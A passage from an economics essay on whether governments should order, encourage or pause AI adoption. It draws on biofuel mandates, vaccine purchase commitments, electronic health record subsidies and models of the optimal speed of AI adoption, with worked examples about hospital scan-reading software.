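Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that output depends equally on the AI's work A and human work H. The standard formula for this elasticity is then

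output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI work (A) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays the same raises output to only 1.24. Without more human work, even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise output to no more than 1.26.

The study covers AI use whether or not an employer ordered it, so it is good evidence of what happens after people start using AI, but not of whether an order makes them start. People who choose to use AI may also gain more from it than people who use it only because they were told to. Pull requests are much closer to coding activity than to releases, so the company that doubled its pull requests may well have released far fewer than twice as many improvements.

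### A fuel that nobody made

An order to use something can also fail because there isn't enough of it. In 2007 nobody was commercially producing cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plants such as switchgrass and from farm waste. That year the US Congress required fuel companies to buy 100 million gallons of it in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012.

The law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to lower each target if it expected less production. The agency cut the target to 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but actual production was zero in both years. Under the short-side rule, demand of 100 million gallons and supply of zero give a quantity of zero, and the mandate did not increase supply in time. A refiner could postpone its purchases for a year, but no fuel was available the next year either.

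The oil industry sued when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected 8.65 million gallons of cellulosic fuel for 2012. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Williams, 2013), the appeals court rejected the projection because the agency had deliberately tilted it to promote growth when the law required an accurate forecast. Judge Williams described the agency's approach as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The EPA later agreed to reconsider its 2013 target as well.

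Courts had upheld other orders that relied on technology nobody had perfected, such as emission limits for diesel engines. Williams reasoned that the engine makers who had to obey those limits had the skill to build cleaner engines, whereas refiners could do little to improve production of a fuel that other companies made. South Korea's teachers were in a similar position to the refiners, because only the publishers could make the AI textbooks better than the paper ones.

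The court also upheld a part of the biofuel programme that looked more promising, the agency's refusal to lower the overall target for advanced biofuels. The agency had reasoned that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could make up the shortfall. American biodiesel plants could produce 2.4 billion gallons, and low production estimates seemed to reflect a lack of buyers. An order to buy can help when producers have capacity but lack buyers, just as India's order to lend helped firms that already wanted more credit. A ministry should therefore find out whether good scan-reading software exists before it fines hospitals for not using it.

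### The case for ordering use

The best argument for ordering people to use AI is that its benefits may come too late to persuade them. In the software company, the estimated gain was 51% three months after a developer adopted AI, 55% after six months and 99% after nine. Someone who finds the tools awkward and gives up after a week misses these later gains. If the tools do become useful, an order can keep people using them long enough to benefit.

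But learning takes time. He and colleagues cite research by Miller and others on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise expectations without giving employees time to build the skills they need. An engineer with a weekly quota may keep using the methods she already knows.

Orders can also protect people who want to experiment. Federal technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them cover to try new things. In a cautious organisation, employees may be blamed for an AI project that fails but not for never trying one. A directive makes the leadership partly responsible for the experiment. It may work less well if staff think the real purpose is to replace them, and Brookings suggests that agencies may have become more hesitant because the Trump administration linked AI to job cuts.

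Some investments are worthwhile only if enough people take part. Suppose a hospital must spend €300,000 to connect scan-reading software to its records, and each doctor who uses the software well produces benefits worth €8,000. The benefits exceed the cost if 50 doctors use it well (€400,000) but not if only 30 do (€240,000). Ordering doctors to use the software might raise the number from 30 to 50. But if the software helps them, most may choose to use it once it is connected, so the hospital might need money for the connection more than an order. The case for compulsion is stronger if the hospital must keep an old system running for the last few doctors who refuse to switch.

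### When ordered use is likely to help

Seat-belt laws save lives. They work well because wearing the belt provides nearly all the benefit, and police can see whether a driver is wearing one. Mandates may work similarly for some AI systems. Software that checks every prescription and blocks dangerous drug combinations can protect patients without much thought from the doctor, so an order to switch it on could provide much of the benefit. An order to use AI that reads medical scans is less promising, because the doctor has to decide when to trust its readings.

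An order to use a system that depends on judgement is more likely to work if it comes from an employer who also provides the tools, training and time. The software company did much of this, and it could change how engineers reviewed code when the volume became too large. A ministry that orders 500 hospitals to use AI has less control over what happens in each one. It could partly make up for this by paying for training and by first testing the product in a few hospitals.

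What is missing is a comparison between organisations that received an order and similar ones that did not. A health ministry could produce one by dividing 60 hospitals at random into three groups of 20. One group would receive the software and training along with an order to use it, another would get the software and training without an order, and the rest would carry on as before for a year. The difference between the first two groups would show what the order added. If each hospital normally misses 40 tumours a year, a group misses 800, and chance would typically make two groups differ by about

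√(800 + 800) = 40.

A 15% improvement would mean 120 fewer missed tumours across all the hospitals, which should be easy to detect unless the hospitals differ greatly. In a single hospital it would mean six fewer, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

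## What can bring about beneficial use without ordering it?

Governments can encourage people to use AI by paying for good results, buying AI for public services, changing who is liable for mistakes, or repealing laws that hinder its use. The United States used payments on a large scale to get hospitals to use electronic health records. Adoption rose quickly, but the benefit to patients is much less clear.

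These measures mostly work by raising demand. Under the short-side rule, they will achieve little where a shortage of supply is what limits use.

### How much AI people use

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The share of firms reporting such use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17.3%. Much of the jump probably came from the new question, since a shop that used AI only to write advertisements could now say yes.

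Use has kept rising under the broader question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 19.8% in early May 2026, and it reached 24.6% in October. The next survey found 24.2%, but the bureau had changed the wording again, to use the administration's term, "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of businesses that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The share answering no also fell, so the slightly lower figure is weak evidence that any business stopped using AI.

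In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the older series that seemed to show large companies losing interest in AI. Use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, use at these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The two series can't show when the dip ended, but large companies clearly did not go on to abandon AI.

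Other surveys give very different totals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a town has one company with 900 workers and nine small firms with 100 workers between them. If only the large company uses AI, and 400 of its staff work with it, then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it in their jobs, and 90% of workers are employed at a firm that has adopted it. The Census results may also be off if AI users are more willing to answer, since only about a tenth of businesses replied when asked last winter for details of their AI use (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026,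 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

Large companies are also more likely than smaller ones to be expanding their use of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

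Adoption figures are a poor measure of benefit. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

### Is demand what limits use?

Europeans can buy most of the same AI products as Americans but use them less. In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), the economists Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin describe surveys they ran with three colleagues in early 2026. In the surveys, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries. The European rates ranged from about 25% in Italy to about 36% in Britain.

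Differences in the workforce and in the kinds of firms that employ them explain between a third and a half of the gap. For example, AI use is higher among educated workers, people under 50 and staff of large firms. Most of the rest is associated with management: American firms more often give their workers AI tools and encourage their use. This suggests that employers can raise use substantially without a quota, though a firm may also encourage AI because its managers already see good uses for it.

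Most firms that don't plan to use AI say it doesn't apply to their business. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that about 63% of firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months gave the Census this reason. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge and the same share cited privacy or security, while only 7% cited cost and 6% a lack of skilled workers. (Firms could give several reasons.) The figures cover one state, but the state's overall results are close to the national ones.

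Firms may call AI "not applicable" for different reasons. A roofing firm may be right that AI has little to offer it. Another may not know what existing products can do, and a third may need a product that nobody sells. Persuasion might help the second firm, but it would waste the roofing firm's time.

Supply limits some of the heaviest users. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* cites the McKinsey survey's finding that operating costs are constraining AI use at several companies. OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked computing power. But for the many firms that use little or no AI, demand is probably the main limit.

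### Matching the measure to the obstacle

A hospital might leave scan-reading software unused for any of these reasons:

| Obstacle | At the hospital | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | It can't afford to connect the software to its records | A subsidy |
| Skills | Nobody on the night shift knows how to use it | Training, or help with installation |
| Poor fit | The software can't read images from old scanners | A reward for a product that can |
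| Legal risk | The hospital fears lawsuits if the software is wrong | Clearer liability rules |
| Distrust | Doctors doubt that it works on their patients | Independent tests on local scans |

A subsidy doesn't remove distrust, because a doctor who thinks the software is unreliable will ignore it even if it is free. Many small firms already pay very little for AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports on a Goldman Sachs survey in which 73% of the owners who used AI had free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Even so, a lack of technical expertise kept rural owners from using it more deeply. The owners surveyed had all taken a Goldman Sachs business course, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

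Cost may still matter more than the 7% in North Carolina suggests. A firm that considers AI irrelevant has no reason to find out the price, and connecting an AI system to old records can cost far more than a subscription.

Many organisations also face more than one obstacle. Suppose that of 100 hospitals without the software, 30 lack only the money, 30 lack only trust in it, and 40 lack both. A subsidy alone would lead 30 hospitals to adopt the software, and a convincing test alone would lead a different 30 to adopt it. Together they would lead all 100 to adopt it. Evaluating the subsidy alone would make it look like a failure at the 40 hospitals that lack both, even though it had removed one of their two obstacles.

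### How an advance market commitment works

If no suitable product exists, a government can promise to pay for one. Economists call this a pull incentive, a payment or guaranteed purchase that rewards a result without requiring anyone to produce it. An advance market commitment is a pull incentive in which payment depends on buyers wanting the product.

The sponsor publishes a standard that the product must meet and promises to top up the price of a certain number of units. Companies decide for themselves whether to develop the product, at their own expense. If one succeeds, independent experts check its product against the standard. Buyers then order as much as they want at a low price, and the sponsor adds the top-up to each sale. In return, the company agrees to keep selling at the low price after the top-ups run out. If no product meets the standard, or nobody orders one that does, the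 sponsor pays nothing.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The vaccines had to suit poor countries and cost no more than $3.50 a dose. Companies got an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses they supplied. Apart from a small guaranteed purchase in the first three years, they earned money only if countries asked for the vaccine.

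The sponsors wanted 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund depended on how much of this it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years was offering 15% of the target, so it could receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If it sold all 300 million doses at the top price, its revenue would be

300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1,275 million,

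or $4.25 a dose.

GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer began supplying pneumococcal vaccines in 2010. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who support such commitments, later compared their uptake with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no commitment behind it. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two vaccines, which differ in many other ways.

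Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the price was too high and that the money subsidised two rich companies. Both companies had largely developed their vaccines before the commitment began, because they expected to sell them in rich countries. A cheaper supplier, the Serum Institute of India, did not get the approval it needed until the end of 2019. Supporters reply that the commitment for this vaccine was mainly meant to get factories built, since the science was already far along.

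The dispute is about what the companies would have done without the commitment, and nobody can observe how long children would have waited for the vaccines. Suppose the commitment brought vaccines to 20 million children a year who would otherwise have waited. If it brought the vaccines forward by two years, the $1.5 billion paid for 40 million extra vaccinations, at about $38 a child on top of the ordinary price. If it brought them forward by five years, the extra cost was $15 a child.

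### A commitment for scan-reading software

A health ministry could offer a similar commitment for software that finds lung cancer at rural hospitals with old scanners. It should pay for cancers found rather than scans processed. For example, it might pay the software company €5,000 for each cancer that a doctor missed on her first reading, the software then marked, and a biopsy confirmed within six months. The doctor would record her reading before seeing the software's marks.

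If 500 hospitals each found six more cancers a year in this way, the ministry would pay

500 × 6 × €5,000 = €15 million a year,

and a fund of €60 million would last four years. If only 50 hospitals used the software this well, the yearly cost would be €1.5 million. The company would also have to promise to sell the software cheaply for some years afterwards.

Unlike a company that charges per scan, one paid this way earns its bonus only if doctors act on the results, so it has a reason to adapt the software to old scanners and train the night shift.

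But the bonus would also reward the company for prompting unnecessary biopsies, which can injure patients. The ministry could deduct €500 for each biopsy that finds nothing. The company would then earn €20,000 instead of €30,000 from a hospital that found six extra cancers but did 20 fruitless biopsies. The ministry would also be paying to find some cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. Deaths avoided would be a better measure, but counting them takes years and far more patients, so few companies would wait for the money.

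### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

The closest large precedent for paying people to use a technology is the HITECH Act of 2009, under which the US government paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper with electronic health records. Castro, in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, puts the federal spending at roughly $40 billion. Hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of the software, not just buy it. At first, for example, they had to enter drug orders by computer for more than 30% of the patients who took medicine. From 2015 the government also penalised hospitals that fell short by cutting its payments to them.

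Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) compared general hospitals, which were eligible for the money, with ineligible ones such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals.

| | Yearly rise in adoption before the payments, 2008–2010 | Yearly rise during the payments, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

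The yearly rise in adoption increased by 11 percentage points at eligible hospitals and by 3.2 at the others. The programme's estimated effect is the difference, about eight points a year, or around 40% of eligible hospitals over five years. The payments very likely caused much of this gap, because it opened when they began, although psychiatric hospitals have different needs from general ones and might have adopted more slowly anyway.

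The evidence that patients benefited is weaker. Leila Agha studied American hospitals from 1998 to 2005, before HITECH, and found that health information technology saved no money and had little effect on deaths, complications or readmissions. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein studied 2008 to 2013 and found that hospitals with more electronic functions at the start had slightly higher death rates, but that death rates fell as these systems matured and as hospitals added functions. The gains were mainly at small and non-teaching hospitals. Staff may have needed time to learn the systems, or hospitals that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more software.

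The payments also left hospitals with systems that often couldn't exchange records. Castro notes that improving this took years of further regulation. A ministry that pays for AI could avoid part of the problem by requiring from the start that the software work with other companies' systems.

### The government as a customer

A government can also create demand without an incentive scheme by using AI in the hospitals, tax offices and armies it already runs.

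Microchips are the best-known example of a technology that developed with the help of government purchases. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. The average price was about $50. By 1968 it had fallen to $2.33, and private customers bought nearly two-thirds of the output. Prices might have fallen without the government, but probably later, because few private buyers would have paid $50 for a part they didn't need.

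The government wanted those chips for a purpose, and engineers would have noticed any failures. South Korea's education ministry, by contrast, backed AI textbooks that many teachers saw no need for. A public hospital group that buys scan-reading software should therefore start from a problem its doctors want to solve, such as a long queue for readings. It can also publish how well the software performed, including on old scanners and at night. Private hospitals could then judge the product without paying for their own trial, which would also help reduce distrust.

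### Liability for leaving a tool unused

Courts can push people towards a technology by holding them liable for harm it would have prevented. In a 1928 storm, two American tugs lost the barges they were towing. Their crews had missed the weather forecasts because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

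Hand later put the reasoning into a formula. A person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose scan-reading software costs €4 a scan and catches one missed tumour in every 2,000 scans, and the delay would have cost that patient €50,000. Then P × L is €25, and a hospital that doesn't use the software is negligent. But false alarms are part of the burden. If they cost another €22 a scan in biopsies and worry, B rises to €26 and the hospital is right to leave the software off.

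Courts usually judge doctors, unlike tug owners, by what others in their profession do. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this discourages doctors from following AI when it departs from normal practice. A doctor who follows such advice and harms the patient may be liable, while one who gives the standard treatment instead will probably not be liable, even if the software was right.

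A legislature could change this by making hospitals liable for harm that a proven tool would have prevented. Some tools may be close to qualifying. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening. But such a liability rule is close to a mandate to use the tool, and doctors who fear a lawsuit may comply in name only. The rule also depends on what counts as proven, since a tool that works in Sweden may do worse on another country's scanners and patients.

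### Removing legal barriers

Some laws reduce demand for AI by making it less useful to buyers. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to read a scan, or six if she also checks the software's marks. For 100 scans, the software raises her work from 500 minutes to 600. If the law allowed the software to clear the 60 most obviously healthy scans on its own, she would read only 40, which would take 240 minutes. A rule that a doctor must read every scan may protect patients, but it also removes most of the hospital's reason to buy the software.

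Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, suspects that some rules of this kind protect professions more than patients. He points out that physicians dominate the boards that oversee health care, and may not want to approve services that compete with them. He also wants simpler data-protection law, so that companies can collect and share data more easily. Going too far could backfire, because weaker protection might add to worries about privacy and security, which were three times as common as worries about cost among the North Carolina firms with no plans for AI.

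Castro is also wary of kill switches, because foreign customers may avoid American AI if the US government can cut them off. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 gives them some reason to worry. A power to stop AI may reduce demand for good uses, although it could also reassure people who fear that nobody could stop a faulty system.

### Should governments choose which uses to support?

Two American think tanks want the government to do much more. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, by Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that markets will adopt less AI than would be best for the country. One reason is spillovers. If one hospital spends €200,000 learning how to use the software well, ten neighbours may copy it for almost nothing, so every hospital has a reason to wait for another to go first.

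Goel and Pearl propose "AI Adoption Accelerators" at colleges, which would use courses, internships and jobs to train young people to install AI at local businesses. The government would reward participating colleges by paying more of their research overhead. The plan fits the evidence fairly well, since lack of knowledge is a common obstacle and firms could decline the help. But part of the case for it is out of date. Goel and Pearl wrote that the gap between small and large firms had begun to narrow only because large firms were using less AI, and large firms' use has since risen strongly.

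Castro's broader plan would have the government pick ten sectors where AI could bring the largest gains over a decade, make particular agencies responsible for them, set adoption targets and fund demonstration projects. Congress would check progress every year. As is usual with such targets, agencies could raise recorded use without raising benefits.

A more basic objection is that officials can't know which uses deserve support. EIG's essay *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, years before lasers read barcodes or carried telephone calls. If inventors can't foresee the best uses of their own work, a ministry probably can't either. The essay adds that the largest AI companies know more than the officials who regulate them, and may get rules written to keep out smaller rivals. An advance market commitment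 could also keep out rivals if its standard happened to describe one company's product.

The essay is mainly about attempts to steer companies away from AI that replaces workers without making firms much more productive. It accepts that government funding for research is useful. Its objection to steering is strong against a list of ten favoured sectors, because the best use may be outside them. It is weaker against paying for fewer missed cancers, because a ministry knows it wants that result and can let others choose the technology. Training and repealing bad rules require even less foresight, because businesses then choose the uses themselves.

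Slow adoption also does not prove that the market is failing. Blandin gives the example of electric motors, which were fairly widely available in the 1880s but brought large productivity gains only in the 1920s. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. If a government had paid factories in 1890 for every steam engine they replaced, adoption would have risen, but much of the money would have gone into layouts that their owners later tore out.

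## When is a pause worth its cost if later use cannot be ordered?

A pause is worthwhile if it prevents serious, lasting harm and people take up the system once the pause ends. It is worth less if the harm continues through other suppliers, if nobody learns anything during the pause, or if users have lost interest by the time the system returns. Lost interest would hardly matter if a government could order good use, because it could tell hospitals, for example, to start using the system well on the day the pause ended. It probably can't, so it has to count any use that never resumes as a loss caused by the pause.

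### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to undo and more information will arrive later. Suppose a hospital can spend €300,000 on scan-reading software now, or wait a year for the results of a trial elsewhere. If the trial shows that the software is useless, waiting saves the hospital €300,000. If the software works, the hospital loses a year of benefits. Economists call the ability to decide later a real option. Because buying now gives up this option, the hospital should buy now only if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost by a good margin.

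If the seller offered a full refund, the hospital could buy the software now and change its mind later. If nobody were running a trial, waiting a year would leave the hospital with the same decision and less time to benefit from the software.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares full deployment, waiting, and a limited pilot. In this model, waiting keeps the option open but teaches a company nothing about using AI in its own work, while a pilot teaches it something without committing it to the full cost. If a pause also bans pilots, hospitals may therefore be no better prepared to use the software when it ends.

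### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system is safe with a probability of 0.8. If it is safe, it yields benefits of 10 a year for two years. If it is unsafe, deploying it does harm of 60 that nobody can undo. Deploying it now is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.

Suppose the government instead pauses the system for a year, learns for certain whether it is safe, and allows it only if it is. The pause is worth

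0.8 × 10 = 8.

The pause gives up expected benefits of 8 in the first year but avoids expected harm of 12, so it is better by 4 than deploying now.

Now suppose that use recovers only to a share r of its normal level after the pause, and that a share L of the expected harm leaks through other suppliers. The pause is then worth

8r − 12L,

and it beats deploying now only if this is more than 4. With no leakage, r must be above 0.5. With full recovery, L must be below one-third.

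| Recovery of use (r) | No leakage | 20% leakage | 33% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

With 80% recovery and 20% leakage, the pause is worth no more than deploying now, although it would survive either problem alone.

Incomplete recovery matters more for a technology with a long life. If the system is useful for ten years, deploying now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 12 = 68, and a pause with full recovery is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so the pause is still better by 4. But if use stays below normal for all nine remaining years, the pause is better only if r is above 68 ÷ 72, or about 94%. Even a short pause can therefore be worse than deploying now if it permanently discourages people from using the system, while one that delays their return by a few months loses much less value.

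Earlier pauses had different outcomes. In 1974 biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments. They had wanted to continue all along, and after a conference in February 1975 they resumed most of the experiments under safety rules. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. But many Europeans already distrusted these crops, and several countries later banned farmers from growing them, so the pause may not be the reason.

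### What the example leaves out

The formula includes the harm from users who switch to a rival during the pause, but not the good. If every user switched to an equally useful and risky rival, the pause would change nothing and should be worth 4, the same as deploying now, but the formula gives 8 − 12 = −4. The formula fits best when careful users obey the pause and reckless ones switch.

A year of testing may also fail to find a fault. If testing detects a fault with probability q, the expected harm from missed faults is 12 × (1 − q). With full recovery and no leakage, pausing is better than deploying now only if q is above two-thirds.

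A pause might be useful even for a system that everyone knows is safe, because rapid adoption can itself do harm. In Chen's model, AI that spreads quickly may displace workers faster than the economy creates new work for them, whereas slow adoption gives institutions time to adjust.

The example also assumes that the choice is all or nothing, that officials can learn without anyone using the system, and that benefits and harm can be measured on a single scale. Economists have examined each of these assumptions.

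### How fast should AI spread?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly AI should spread across an economy. AI's output grows faster than the old technology's, but AI may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some industries that have adopted AI cannot switch back to the old technology. The damage is proportional to AI's abilities. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

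In their numerical example, the chance that AI leads to a disaster is 20% at first, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Even if one were coming, there would be a 37% chance that it had not arrived after 20 years. After 20 quiet years, the probability that one is still coming is therefore

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) = 8%.

An industry should switch to AI when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the industry cannot switch back, times the cost of being stuck. Industries where AI could do the least damage should switch first. In the example, half of the industries using AI cannot switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times an industry's output. The best path for adoption starts slowly, then speeds up, and is complete after about 40 years.

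That is when AI's output grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, although AI is then more useful. Suppose that being stuck costs an industry a net 1 in the first year, and that this cost grows as fast as AI. With future costs discounted at 4% a year, the total is

1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 71 at the slower rate, or

1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038) = 500 at the faster rate.

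Faster growth therefore makes the loss from a permanent mistake about seven times as large. It also makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay removes only a small part of them.

The result changes if mistakes are smaller or easier to correct. If every industry could switch back, each should adopt AI as soon as it outperformed the old technology. Faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner if the damage is smaller than AI's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They stress how little anyone knows about the numbers.

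Recovery is not a problem in their model. An industry that has waited 40 years adopts AI as soon as it is allowed to, so r equals 1. This is plausible for companies that are eager to use AI because they don't bear all the harm, but less so for a hospital whose doctors doubt the software.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's dangers as time passes, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

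His model has two periods. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, has a 40% chance of being harmful, and does damage of 30 in each period if it is. The expected result of using it in the first period is

10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2.

If nobody could learn anything, the second period would look just as bad, and a government should keep AI out. But suppose that full use in the first period reveals the truth, and that people can stop if AI is harmful. There is then a 60% chance of a further benefit of 10. Ignoring discounting, the two periods together are worth

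−2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4.

Even a government that expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore want people to use it for a while. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, compared with when nobody learns anything. An optimistic government is one that would adopt AI without learning more.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
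|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower for an optimistic government, perhaps faster for a pessimistic one |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimistic government, no change for a pessimistic one |

Gans expects learning in the lab to work for drugs and buildings, which behave in tests much as they do in ordinary use. It works less well when AI changes how people behave. A ministry can use a pause to test scan-reading software on old scans whose results it already knows, but it can't learn from those tests whether doctors will look less carefully after relying on the software for a year.

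If a pause teaches the government nothing in the earlier example, deploying the system afterwards is worth 0.8 × 10 − 12 = −4. The government should then never deploy it, so the pause is worth 0, less than the 4 from deploying now. Suppose it instead lets a tenth of users try the system in the first year, and that this does a tenth of the good or harm and reveals the truth. The trial is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.6,

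almost as much as the ideal pause. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments of this kind instead of a pause in development. They suit hosted systems better than open weights.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI could raise consumption by 10% a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. It is then worth running the AI for longer if

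yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate.

At a risk of 1% a year, the left side is 6%, so people should use the AI. At 2%, it is 12%, so they should switch it off at once. Jones made up both risks to show how much the decision depends on them.

As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling instead adds half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

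In a second model, society adopts AI permanently or not at all, and faces the whole risk at once. On the more cautious view of consumption, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

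These limits don't show whether a pause is worthwhile, and Jones says it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* with a six-month pause that cuts a yearly extinction risk of 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In his model, the economy grows 30% a year with AI and 2% without it. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good, because it delays this growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value, and then only if the pause achieves the larger cut in risk or people give the future a lot of weight. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%.

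Governments can also fund safety research without pausing AI deployment. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Spending on research wouldn't interrupt anyone's use of AI, so use wouldn't have to recover afterwards, but the spending helps only if the research succeeds.

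### What a pause has to achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines how productive safety research must be for a pause to work. In his scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of a catastrophe below a ceiling while delaying AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without further safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so the research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a developer devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. Developing the model takes 18 months at full speed, so with the year's delay the regulator has 30 months.

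If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the 17 months become 34 and the regulator can't keep both promises. Gan calculates that to keep both, productivity must be at least 57% of the assumed level, and somewhat higher in practice because the developer also needs computing power to build the model.

His main proposal is to do the safety research first and then develop the model at the original pace. Because computing power quadruples every year in his scenario, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep that pace, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Even if research is only just productive enough for this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

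The figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. But the argument applies even if the numbers are wrong. If a developer only serves customers during a pause, the pause adds no safety knowledge, and people remain exposed to the models already in use. OpenAI's August pause was more promising because the company moved researchers and computing power to safety work.

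### Comparing the instruments

Officials have alternatives to a full pause, each of which requires different knowledge.

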